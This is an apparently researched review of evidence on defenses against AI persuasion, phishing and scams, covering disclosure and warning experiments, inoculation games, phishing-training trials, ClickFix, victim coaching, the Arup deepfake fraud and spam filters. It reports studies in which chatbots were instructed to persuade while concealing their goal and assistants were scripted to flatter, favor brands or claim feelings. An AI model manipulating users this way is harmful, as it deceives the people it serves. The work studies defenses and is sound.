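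Without any disclosure, participants moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no difference; people who saw it moved 13.1 points. Nearly everyone in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal. They moved only 6.3 points. The disclosed method was to "use facts and evidence", which gives people little reason to be wary, so most of the reduction probably came from the information about the chatbot's purpose.

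A much vaguer warning had a similar proportional effect in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). The paper reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans and has not yet been peer reviewed. Before talking to a chatbot about politics, some participants read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. The warning did not reveal whether this chatbot had an agenda, and described no tactic other than one-sidedness. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 46 percent. In one experiment, another group also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this added no significant protection.

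The reduction looks smaller in absolute terms, at about 2 points on a 100-point scale. But it did not vary significantly between topics, or between chatbots told to use facts and those told to use emotional appeals. This is some evidence that a general warning would still help if an attacker changed tactics.

The experiments used different models and topics, and DISARM repeated its warnings throughout the conversation, so the difference between 46 and 78 can't be attributed to DISARM's tactic labels alone. A direct test would give one group the agent's agenda and another group the agenda plus the tactic labels.

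If knowing the agenda turns out to matter most, an attacker can't make the warning ineffective by switching tactics. But someone has to reveal the agenda, which a scammer won't do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the chatbot's operator reports, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. The general warning doesn't need the operator's cooperation, but it applies equally to honest chatbots. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI overall, but did not test whether the warning also led people to discount accurate and balanced advice.

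### Live warnings compared with advance briefings

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested live warnings from a working detector. The browser tool checks each of an AI assistant's replies for five patterns: flattery or excessive agreement, favoritism toward a brand, claims to have human feelings, unrequested changes to the user's work, and harmful guidance. When it finds one, a cartoon dog alerts the user. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with an assistant whose script included these patterns.

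Participants without the tool followed 71.7 percent of the assistant's steered recommendations, while those who saw live warnings followed 53.7 percent. Participants who had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. If anything, having to respond seemed to weaken the benefit of the warnings. Briefing people on the patterns beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed the recommendations, but each group had only about thirty people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

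The live warnings helped, but they didn't teach participants to recognize the patterns. Participants could flag replies they found manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged a reply that contained one of the patterns. They flagged the assistant's claims to have human feelings most often, 14 percent of the time, and still followed 73.3 percent of the recommendations that came with those claims. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which people who noticed that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

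This kind of defense protects people only while the detector is running, and only against patterns it recognizes. The scripted assistant used exactly the five patterns that the classifier looked for, so this experiment, like the DISARM one, tested the case where the defender's list is complete.

### Inoculation

The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to disease from a vaccine. The method, called inoculation, warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example, and explains what is wrong with it. McGuire's experiments dealt with particular arguments, but many recent versions teach techniques in the hope that people will recognize them on any subject.

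The best-known attempt to teach people these tactics is *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players gain followers by spreading misinformation, and learn six techniques as they play: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories, and provoking outrage. Other researchers use videos of a minute or two.

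In seven studies with nearly 30,000 people, *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* found that videos improved recognition of manipulation techniques, with effect sizes (d, here and below) from 0.28 for scapegoating to 0.68 for false dichotomies. One of the studies ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where recognition rose by about 5 percent on average in a one-question test roughly 18 hours later.

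Recognizing a technique is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five experiments, with 7,286 people, on inoculation against emotional manipulation. The training helped people identify the manipulation, but it helped them tell true from false only when it also prompted them to think about accuracy.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

Suppose someone reads 50 true and 50 false headlines, and rejects 30 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones. After a training course, they reject 40 of the false ones. If they still reject 10 of the true ones, they have become better at telling true from false, which psychologists call discrimination. If they now reject 20 of the true ones, they have become more suspicious of headlines in general. A study that reports results only for the false headlines can't distinguish these outcomes.

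Many early studies of *Bad News* had this problem. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed the data with signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell true from false separately from a tendency to answer "false". They found that in all but two cases, *Bad News* had made players more suspicious without improving that ability. The same year, Graham, Skov and colleagues reported the same pattern in new data from 353 Canadian students (*Mixed News about the Bad News Game*).

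One of the two exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India. It used one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier to judge. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. Participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Their suspicion did not change significantly either. Each test had only two true and six false headlines, which makes it a weak measure of judgment.

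Researchers who had developed inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They concluded that both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information and did not make them more suspicious overall.

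In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article on the dispute, Tom Stafford moves partly back toward thinking that inoculation works. But he points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as using false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, combining them would not remove it.

*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), co-written by leading inoculation researchers, partly supports the criticism of the games. The study added exercises in which players judged headlines and learned whether they had been right. In an experiment with 2,558 people, those who only played *Bad News* became more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Those who also did the exercises became slightly better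 at it, and their suspicion rose less.

The case for videos is stronger than the case for games, because the critics' reanalysis covered only games. *Bad News* on its own seems more likely to make players more suspicious of everything than to make them much better at telling misleading messages from honest ones. That suspicion can still be useful when being fooled would do serious harm and ignoring an honest message would do little, as with an unexpected request to transfer savings. It is much less useful for news or medical advice, where most of what people read is true.

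### Techniques that the training did not cover

A 2020 review, *Citizens Versus the Internet*, stated that inoculation "is ineffective in the face of unexpected or novel deceptive techniques". *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that found "umbrella protection", meaning that people also resisted arguments the inoculation had not mentioned. Both claims can be true, because a new argument is a smaller change than a new technique.

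Encouraging evidence suggests that learning about a manipulation technique helps people resist it when it is used on a different subject, which corresponds to a new pretext in a scam. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* found that a short video about flawed argumentation in general helped people with both kinds of extremist material. It also cites an experiment in which learning how the tobacco industry used fake experts made people more resistant to fake experts on climate change.

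*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) is the most direct test of whether teaching some techniques protects people against others. In two experiments with a total of 2,188 people, players of the game *Bad News* rated misinformation that had gone viral on social media, some of which used none of the six techniques in the game. Playing made people more resistant to the techniques the game taught, with an effect of 0.37, and had a smaller protective effect against the others.

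Greater suspicion could produce the same result. Someone who trusts all headlines less after the game will trust headlines that use techniques the game didn't teach less too, without having learned anything about those techniques. The table gives the changes in discrimination and suspicion after *Bad News*, as compiled by Seabrooke and colleagues. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

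| Experiment | Change in discrimination | Change in suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, experiment 1 | 0.02 | 0.37* |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, experiment 2, headline set A | 0.13* | 0.19* |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, experiment 2, headline set B | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Leder and colleagues, game only | −0.05 | 0.35* |
| Leder and colleagues, game and feedback exercises | 0.06* | 0.16* |

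In experiment 1, suspicion rose by 0.37, as much as the study's reported resistance to taught techniques, while discrimination hardly changed. Neither experiment had a control group that skipped the game, so taking the test twice may also explain some of the change. Players may therefore have learned only to be more suspicious, even in the best available evidence for protection against untaught techniques.

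Training can also have narrow effects within a single subject. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested an inoculation that focused on accuracy. The inoculation made people slightly better at judging false statements in favor of delaying climate action (0.11), but it did not help them judge true statements in favor of delay, or true or false statements in favor of acting.

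### Remembering the lesson when it matters

Most trials test people right after the training, but a scam may arrive months later. Of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), 35 measured the effect immediately. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarizes research that followed people for about a month after they had read a text, played a game or watched a video. The researchers tracked whether participants remembered the content and still felt motivated to resist. Some participants got a booster after about ten days, and boosters that refreshed their memory of the content prolonged the protection. If forgetting is the main problem, a list of red flags that people saw only once, a year ago, may give them very little protection.

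People also have to notice that the lesson applies. In the YouTube study, an on-screen question about manipulation reminded viewers to use what they had learned. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* used a simulated feed that mixed manipulative posts with ordinary ones, and nothing prompted participants to look for manipulation. The benefit was limited, as the title indicates. Scam messages similarly arrive among ordinary ones, without a prompt.

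### Phishing and fraud training

Simulated phishing tests whether people apply their training unprompted. An employer sends its staff harmless imitations of fraudulent emails and records who clicks. Clicking usually opens a page immediately that explains which signs the person missed, a method known as embedded training.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a US hospital system received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). The failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower among employees who got embedded training than among those who did not. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference. Most people who reached a training page spent a minute or less on it.

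The choice of lure affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a link to update an email password, while about 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. An attacker who tries both will gain much more by switching to the better lure than the employer gained from its training. Both messages seem to come from the employer and differ only in their pretext.

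An earlier trial had an even less favorable result. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Embedded training did not make them more resistant to phishing, and it may have made them more likely to fall for later emails. Warnings on suspicious emails did help. Like the *AI Watchdog* experiment, the trial suggests that pointing out a threat when it appears works better than explaining threats beforehand.

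Fraud education seems to work better when people know they are making a financial decision. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, found that short online lessons, as text or video, made people less willing to put money into fraudulent investments. The effect faded over the following months, but a reminder helped preserve it. The Consumer Fraud Research Group had recommended such lessons in 2006 but had not tested them. Participants in the 2022 experiment were evaluating investment offers in a survey, whereas the hospital employees were working through their email, which may explain much of the difference in results.

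### The missing trial

In all of these experiments, the researchers fixed the attack before they knew how people would respond to the defense. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ensured this by never sending the chatbot's server information about which disclosure a participant had seen. This is good practice for measuring the effect of a disclosure, but it doesn't test an attacker who adapts to the defense.

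A trial that included such an attacker could randomly assign people to four groups. One would get no defense, one would learn a list of tactics, one would read a general warning about hidden motives, and one would follow a procedure that doesn't depend on the tactic used, such as checking any request through a separate channel. Half of each group would face an AI attacker with fixed instructions, and the other half would face one that had seen the group's defense and could revise its approach after each round of conversations. The trial would measure how much of each defense's benefit remains once the attacker can adapt.

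To separate the novelty claim from the retry claim, an experiment would need two versions of the adaptive attacker, one limited to the tactics people had learned, in any wording or order, and one with no restrictions. If the restricted attacker did just as well, repeated trying would be enough to explain the defense's failure. If the unrestricted attacker did much better, independent coders could read its successful conversations and judge whether the wording, the pretext or the psychological mechanism was new.

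Each round would need new participants, because people who have already met the attacker may be warier or more tired. Researchers could test a smaller group repeatedly to find out which happens. Some participants in every group should also talk to an honest adviser, since a defense that makes people reject all advice would otherwise look like a success. The researchers should measure whether participants take an action with a small real cost, such as giving up part of their payment for taking part, and should test them again a month later.

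Testing an adaptive attacker would take a manageable number of participants. With about 500 people per group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured the effect of their disclosure to within about 2.4 points. Trying ten approaches on 500 trained people each would take 5,000 participants, far fewer than took part in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The researchers would then have to test the most successful approach on new people, because the best of ten results is usually partly luck. They would also have to decide whether to publish it, since a successful trial would produce tested instructions for defeating the training.

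## Field records of phishing and scams that outran the warnings

Unlike the attackers in those trials, real fraudsters can study a defense and change their approach. Banks, police forces, security companies and consumer groups have recorded four recent changes in attacks that the standard advice did not cover. These records rarely compare people who saw a warning with people who didn't, so they are better evidence of how attacks changed than of why victims fell for them.

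### Messages without mistakes

Language models have made the old advice to look for bad spelling and grammar less useful. Jon Stockton, fraud director at Columbia Bank, told Straight Arrow that the models can also copy a victim's usual grammar and tone.

Phishing emails still contain mistakes, however. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) randomly sampled 6,000 emails from a phishing database run by APWG, an anti-phishing industry group, and classified 3,937 of them as spear phishing, or phishing aimed at a particular person or organization. Language models acting as judges rated the language of 51 percent of these emails as natural, and 8.6 percent of the emails as personalized. For emails that the researchers generated with a GPT model from people's social-media posts, the figures were 100 percent natural and 92 percent personalized.

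About half of the real emails therefore still contained something that a language model flagged as unnatural. The share is probably lower among emails that deceive their targets, because the database depends on reports and people are more likely to report emails that look wrong. Some of the sample also seems to predate the widespread use of chatbots.

A spelling mistake is still a reason for suspicion, but correct spelling has become less reassuring. Suppose that one in ten unexpected email requests is phishing, and that 5 percent of the honest ones contain a noticeable mistake. If nine out of ten phishing emails contain mistakes, an email without any has about a 1 percent chance of being phishing. That chance rises to about 6 percent if 49 percent of phishing emails contain mistakes, and to over 10 percent if none do. Someone who still relies on spelling to spot phishing will trust phishing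 emails more often than before.

The number of additional victims that good grammar produces is harder to estimate. According to SC Media, Microsoft in 2025 put the click-through rate at 54 percent for AI-automated phishing emails and 12 percent for conventional ones. Good grammar is unlikely to explain all of that gap, because the pretext alone can make a very large difference, as it did in the hospital trial by Ho and colleagues. A comparison of wording therefore has to keep the pretext the same.

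This change affects only the wording, and other warning signs remain. Serena Sullivan, a professor of cybersecurity in San Diego, got an email supposedly from her department chair, saying he urgently needed her phone number because he was in a meeting. She told Straight Arrow that she noticed the urgency, the appeal to authority, and the use of a Yahoo address instead of a university account. Most people who receive such emails don't teach cybersecurity, so her success is weak evidence of how well these signs protect everyone else.

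### ClickFix

The cybersecurity experts who spoke to Straight Arrow all advised never clicking on emailed links. Tom's Guide's *AI scams are getting scary realistic*, a consumer article that lists four red flags, also tells readers not to download documents from unsolicited emails. Both pieces of advice concern links or documents that arrive with a message.

In a ClickFix attack, the attacker uses a web page to convince visitors that something needs fixing and to persuade them to run a command on their own computer. The command does the damage that a malicious attachment would otherwise have done. People who have learned to distrust links and attachments may not think to distrust instructions on a page they already have open.

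Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025), a short version of the company's annual threat report, describes "widespread adoption" of ClickFix and explains that it bypasses traditional phishing protections. SC Media's account of the 2025 findings calls it the most common way for attackers to first gain access to a system. SC Media also reports that AI contributed to its rise. A year later, Microsoft (2026) still listed ClickFix-style tricks among the techniques that work, along with phishing and impersonation.

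The older advice still covers most phishing emails. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that Microsoft detected 8.3 billion of them in the first three months of 2026, the vast majority of which used links. Phishing with QR codes also surged. A QR code can hide a link inside a picture, so some people who are careful with links may not recognize it as one.

These figures are compatible with ClickFix being a leading way for attackers to gain access, because the email figures count attempts and the access figures count successes. A method that the usual advice doesn't cover could be rare among attempts but common among successes. However, the two sets of figures come from different periods, so they can't show how much more often ClickFix succeeds.

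Card fraud has changed in a similar way. Banks introduced one-time passcodes so that stolen card details alone would not be enough to make a purchase. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which compiles figures from British banks, criminals now talk customers into revealing the codes. The codes still limit the damage, since the average loss in an online or telephone purchase with stolen card details has fallen from about £300 to £132 in roughly a decade. When security software blocks an action, attackers can often get the victim to perform it. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, says in the same report that older methods such as malware and remote access have declined in the UK, while manipulation has increased.

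ClickFix uses a new pretext and channel to exploit people's long-standing tendency to follow official-looking instructions to get past an obstacle. The most useful defense is probably a rule about the action itself, such as never running a command that a web page supplies. Most people almost never need to run such commands, so the rule would rarely inconvenience them, and it applies whatever pretext the page uses. Programmers would find it much harder to follow because they copy commands from web pages all the time.

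### Coaching victims past the bank's warning

Banks try to stop fraud just before a payment by showing the customer a warning or having staff question them. Scammers have responded by preparing victims for the warning.

*The Psychology of Scams* reports interviews with twenty people who had transferred at least £500 to a scammer. The British consumer organization Which? commissioned the interviews in the summer of 2022. One interviewee, called Ruth in the report, lost £9,000 to a caller who claimed to work in her bank's fraud department. He described each screen of the payment process before it appeared and told her what to press. Before the fraud warning came up, he told her to expect it and explained how to override it.

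The scammer who called Aliyah, 19, used her bank's warning to support his story. He told her that a warning would appear with the first payment and that he would remove it for the next. Her bank did not repeat the warning for a payee she had already paid, so none appeared with the second payment. Aliyah took this as proof that the caller controlled her account. Scammers can prepare such scripts because anyone with an account at the bank can see its warnings. Carlini and colleagues' rule that a defender should assume the attacker knows the defense therefore applies to bank warnings.

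In August 2026, the Australian bank ANZ warned that scammers were increasingly coaching victims on what to tell their bank. ANZ's *Would I lie to you?* (2026) describes customers who come into branches with rehearsed cover stories. Some wear headphones or keep a phone in their pocket so a scammer can tell them what to say as they talk to staff. In cryptocurrency scams, scammers teach victims to say that they did their own research and that nobody is helping them. They also tell victims that the bank doesn't want them to make money with crypto, so that the bank's questions seem to confirm the claim. Regional Australia Bank's *Are you being coached?* describes the same method and also reports that it is growing, though neither bank gives figures.

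Coaching victims to lie to their bank is a new step in the scam script, but it relies on the old methods of secrecy and isolation. ANZ has turned this step into a warning sign by telling customers that anyone who instructs them to lie to their bank is probably a scammer. Scammers can't easily skip the step if honest answers would lead the bank to stop the payment. However, a victim who believes in an investment may be able to answer every question honestly and need no coaching.

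British loss figures suggest that fraud against this second kind of victim is a growing problem. In authorized push payment fraud, scammers trick people into sending money from their own accounts. UK Finance divides these scams into two groups. In redirection scams, the victim means to pay a real supplier, employer or bank, but the money goes to an impostor. In malicious-payee scams, which include fake investments, romances and online sellers, the money goes to the intended person or firm, but that payee is fraudulent.

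Redirection losses fell from more than half of all losses from this kind of fraud in 2020 to just under a quarter, or about £139 million, in 2025. Malicious-payee losses rose by 35 percent in 2025 to £437 million, including a record £221.5 million from investment scams. UK Finance thinks that warnings and checks on the account holder's name help more against redirection, because they can reveal that the account belongs to somebody else. Investors who trust the firm they are paying will probably go ahead "regardless of warnings".

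This is plausible but hard to prove from the totals. Investment and romance scams may take years to come to light, and UK Finance counts the loss when someone confirms the fraud. So some of the record losses in 2025 come from scams that began earlier, perhaps before the warnings that customers see now. UK Finance says these delays can't explain the whole rise, but it represents the banks, which have an interest in showing that the fastest-growing frauds start on other companies' platforms.

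### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The message described a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Police said the employee was suspicious at first, Dezeen reports. He then joined a video conference with deepfakes, AI-generated imitations that looked and sounded like colleagues he recognized.

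Over the following week, the employee made fifteen transfers to five bank accounts. Fortune (2024) puts the total at $25.6 million. He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters, and Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports that the police heard about it on January 29. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* quotes the company confirming that "fake voices and images were used".

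Warnings about unexpected requests for secret payments cover the original message, and the employee did become suspicious. Then what looked like several colleagues on a video call reassured him. Until recently, seeing colleagues on a call was fairly reliable evidence of their identity because nobody could fake them. The fraudsters used video in a new way, but the authority of a senior executive and the demand for secrecy were familiar tactics.

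The fraudsters also controlled the check, because they had arranged the call. If the employee had instead phoned the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory, the quality of the deepfakes wouldn't have mattered. He eventually made a similar check by contacting headquarters, and doing so before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss.

The case shows that this kind of attack can succeed, but not how often it does. The police said at the time that they had never encountered a fake video conference in such a scheme, and calls that targets see through may never make the news. In the UK, losses from scams that impersonate a chief executive or other senior manager were £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021.

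### Whether the underlying levers have changed

Many fraud specialists would say that these cases combine new technology with familiar manipulation. Experts made this argument to Straight Arrow, and current advice often reflects it. ConsumerAffairs calls pressure to pay quickly and secretly a "huge red flag". The Take Five campaign, as summarized by UK Finance (2026), tells people that "only criminals will try to rush or panic you". Such advice lists levers, the pressures that make people comply. If scammers keep using urgency, authority and secrecy, the list doesn't need updating whenever they change their wording or pretext.

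The longest series of coded messages partly supports this argument. Longtchi and Xu (2024), in *Characterizing the Evolution of Psychological Tactics and Techniques Exploited by Malicious Emails*, collected 60 malicious emails for each year from 2004 to 2024. Pressure to act immediately appeared in 22 of the emails from 2004 and 23 of those from 2024. Offers of a reward dropped from about 30 emails a year between 2007 and 2010 to a dozen or fewer between 2014 and 2020. A single doctoral student coded all 1,260 emails. The emails also came from five kinds of source, so the drop in rewards may partly reflect where the team found them.

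Earlier research suggests that the mix of persuasion tactics in phishing can also change. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes a study by Zielinska and colleagues in which appeals to scarcity and to earlier commitments became more common in phishing emails over time. Another study in the survey examined 208 phishing emails about Covid-19 and found that, although the pretext was new, the most common methods were familiar ones, including authority, liking, fear and urgency.

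All of these studies rely on lists drawn up in advance, so they can't easily reveal a new manipulation tactic. Coders with a list of nine techniques will either fit a message into one of the nine or leave it out. The categories can also be very broad. Khadka (2024), in *Persuasion and Phishing*, coded 200 phishing emails from 2014 to 2023 and found authority in 116 and distraction in 171. Khadka's example for the false relationship category is an email that addresses its reader as a "valued customer". A category that broad will probably apply to phishing emails for as long as people write them, but it will also apply to a large share of legitimate business email.

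Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, studied 102,054 reports that the public submitted to the scam-reporting website BBB Scam Tracker between February 2024 and October 2025. Some of the researchers work at the company Charm Security. The team sorted the reports into 18 scam scripts and looked for nine persuasion techniques, including authority, urgency, fear and the promise of riches. About 76 percent of the reports contained at least two techniques, and each additional technique was associated with a 26 percent higher expected loss. This doesn't show that adding techniques makes a scam more effective, because a longer scam gives the scammer more chances both to use different techniques and to take more money.

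Ma and colleagues also grouped the reports into campaigns by shared phone numbers, email addresses, websites and internet addresses. The largest campaign had 3,809 reports and covered all 18 scripts. If one group ran the whole campaign, someone who had learned to recognize one of its scripts would still have faced 17 others. But some of the reports may come from separate groups that used the same services. Either way, the result favors teaching people the nine techniques rather than individual scripts, because the scripts combine those techniques in different ways.

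New scripts would be hard to find in this collection. In the first round of automatic sorting, about 36 percent of the reports didn't fit any recurring topic. The researchers attribute this to noisy and varied reports, which is probably right for most of them, but a new script with only a few victims would also have been left unsorted.

The table compares the three levers with the changes described above. It leaves out error-free writing, which can accompany any of them.

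| Approach | Urgency | Authority | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClickFix | possible but not necessary | often implied by an official-looking page | not necessary |
| Coaching by a supposed bank employee | yes, a threat to the account | yes | yes, from the real bank |
| Coaching by a supposed investment adviser | sometimes | sometimes, as financial expertise | yes, from the real bank |
| Arup video call | not prominent in press accounts | yes | yes |

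The specialists' argument is strong for coaching and the Arup fraud but weaker for ClickFix, which can look like routine computer maintenance. Sara Prior, a Californian who spoke to Straight Arrow, lost $1,200 to a supposed agency that offered a meeting with the rapper Eminem. She exchanged emails with the agency for several days and agreed to pay in small amounts. She described no threat, deadline or demand for secrecy, but the agency exploited her hope of meeting a celebrity. Adding hope to the list would cover her case but would also cause more false alarms.

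Even where the levers are present, recognizing them may not be enough. Sullivan saw them and ignored the request, while the Arup employee was suspicious and paid anyway after the fraudsters reassured him. Ruth asked her caller how she could know he wasn't a fraudster. He praised the question and read out her recent transactions. A list of levers can make people suspicious, but they also need a means of verification outside the scammer's control.

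Scammers' continued use of the same manipulation tactics also gives little reason to think that warnings about them work. Longtchi and Xu looked for signs that effective defenses had forced attackers to abandon any of their methods, and found none. If recognizing urgency reliably protected people, scammers would have a reason to stop using it. They may still use it because enough people fail to recognize it, or because it works even on people who do. Warnings may also protect many people, but leave scammers able to profit from those who remain vulnerable, as in Herley's model.

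### What the loss figures can show

People most often cite total losses as proof that defenses are failing. Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), which summarizes the FBI's annual report. Straight Arrow puts losses reported to the FTC at roughly $16 billion, up 25 percent, although it dates the figure to 2025 in one place and to 2024 in another. The two totals can't be added because a victim may report the same loss to both agencies.

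Most of the increase in losses reported to the FBI comes from a rise in the number of complaints. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints rose 17 percent, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, in a year. The average loss per complaint rose about 7 percent. The additional complaints could reflect more crime or more victims coming forward. If the share of victims who report rose from one in ten to one in eight, complaints would increase by 25 percent without any additional fraud. Experts told Straight Arrow that both agencies undercount losses, but an undercount can produce a false trend only if its size changes.

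It is even harder to tell how much of the increase is due to AI. Centrella, the former Secret Service official, told Straight Arrow that the rise was almost certainly due to AI. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives the number as 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of the total reported. Even if none of these losses would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the year's increase.

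The FBI's count probably misses a lot of AI use, because victims usually can't tell what wrote an email. The FBI says the true figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some complaints may also mention AI for another reason, such as a fake investment that promised profits from AI trading software. The figures therefore neither confirm nor rule out Centrella's explanation.

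Losses can also rise while people are getting better at resisting scams. The total depends on how many attempts scammers make, what share succeed, and how much each success brings in. BioCatch counted 62 percent more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025. UK Finance recorded only 7 percent more cases of authorized push payment fraud that year, though losses from this fraud rose by 19 percent. If both counts described the same attacks, the share of attempts that succeeded would have fallen by about a third. This is only an illustration, because the counts come from different sets of banks and better detection would also raise BioCatch's count.

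Falling losses can be just as misleading. Which?'s *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* describes scammers who persuade victims to approve card payments instead of bank transfers. British banks don't yet publish figures for this kind of card fraud. If warnings on bank transfers pushed some scammers toward cards, published transfer losses would fall, and the warnings would seem to have prevented frauds that were now taking place through card payments.

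## Field evidence that defenders learn

Measurements of individual defenses can show whether defenders are keeping up, which total losses can't. The best measurements cover email filters and the lists of dangerous websites that browsers check. Both defenses learn from attacks on some people and then protect others, so they are a good test of whether defenders learn outside the laboratory.

### From one report to everyone's protection

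Suppose someone gets an email about a parcel stuck in customs, with a link to a page that asks for card details. They click the report button. The email provider now has the message and a person's judgment that it is malicious. Software groups the report with similar ones, and an analyst or another program opens the link. If the page is fake, the provider picks out features that other copies probably share, such as the web address, an attached file or a pattern of words. It adds these to a blocklist or retrains its filter on the message, checks that the change doesn't block legitimate mail, and sends the update to all its servers.

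The provider can also remove copies it has already delivered. Microsoft, which sells this service, calls it an "increasingly critical backstop".

One report can therefore protect everyone who uses the same provider, while the attacker has to find a new way in. The people it protects don't have to remember a warning or even know the attack existed.

How useful a report is depends on which features the defender picks out. Blocking one web address stops one page, and the attacker may have hundreds. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from a single phishing address and writes rules to cover the whole campaign. The rules found 77,391 addresses that were not in the researchers' original data, and security scanners later flagged 80.5 percent of them as malicious. The paper gives an average of 751.4 new malicious addresses per campaign, although this seems to include addresses that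 no scanner had flagged.

Attackers try to break this process at the checking stage. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that most modern phishing sites use cloaking. A cloaked site shows its fake login page to ordinary visitors and a harmless page or an error message to anything that looks like a security company's crawler. Many phishing emails also link to an innocent-looking address that forwards the visitor to the phishing site.

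### How well spam filters work

Virus Bulletin, a security-testing organization, runs the same live mail through competing filters. Its May 2026 test, described in *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), ran eleven products on 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones. Eight of the products caught between 99.898 and 99.988 percent of the spam, with the best missing 12 messages, and blocked no legitimate mail.

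The free, open-source filter Rspamd caught only 68.0 percent of the same spam and blocked 3.3 percent of the legitimate mail, while its paid version caught 93.0 percent of the spam. Răileanu and Luca don't explain the gap, but a plausible reason is that the paid version has fresher information about current attacks. If so, much of a filter's value comes from its updates rather than the program itself.

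Filters also seem to have improved most where they used to be weak. Virus Bulletin (2012) found them lagging on phishing. In another of its older tests, described in iTnews' *Test shows anti-spam products less effective*, more than half of the products missed at least a tenth of the phishing emails. In May 2026, nine of the eleven products caught more than 99.5 percent. The products and the mail have changed too much for an exact comparison, but attackers have had years to adapt, and these filters still catch nearly everything in the test.

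The published results probably make the industry look better than it is, because half of the companies tested chose to keep their results private. The test mail also came from services that collect spam in bulk, so the results provide little evidence about messages written for one person.

Some of the hardest messages in the test got their credibility from real companies. One warned the recipient that their Danish web address was about to be suspended. The attacker sent it through Jira, a widely used system for handling support requests, so it passed the checks that confirm who sent an email. Another, probably sent from a hijacked business account, contained only a short note about a purchase order, with the malicious link inside an attached Word document. In both cases, the attackers moved the dangerous part to a place that filters are less likely to scan.

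The figures for Gmail, the largest provider, are Google's own claims, and Gmail was not among the products with published results in the May 2026 test. Google product manager Kumaran writes in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits a new language model with blocking 20 percent more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. A filter that already stops 99.9 percent of spam can't stop 20 percent more of the same spam, so the two claims must use different baselines or definitions. Google also says that users reported 35 percent fewer scams in their inboxes than a year earlier. That could be because fewer scams arrived or because the scams were harder to recognize.

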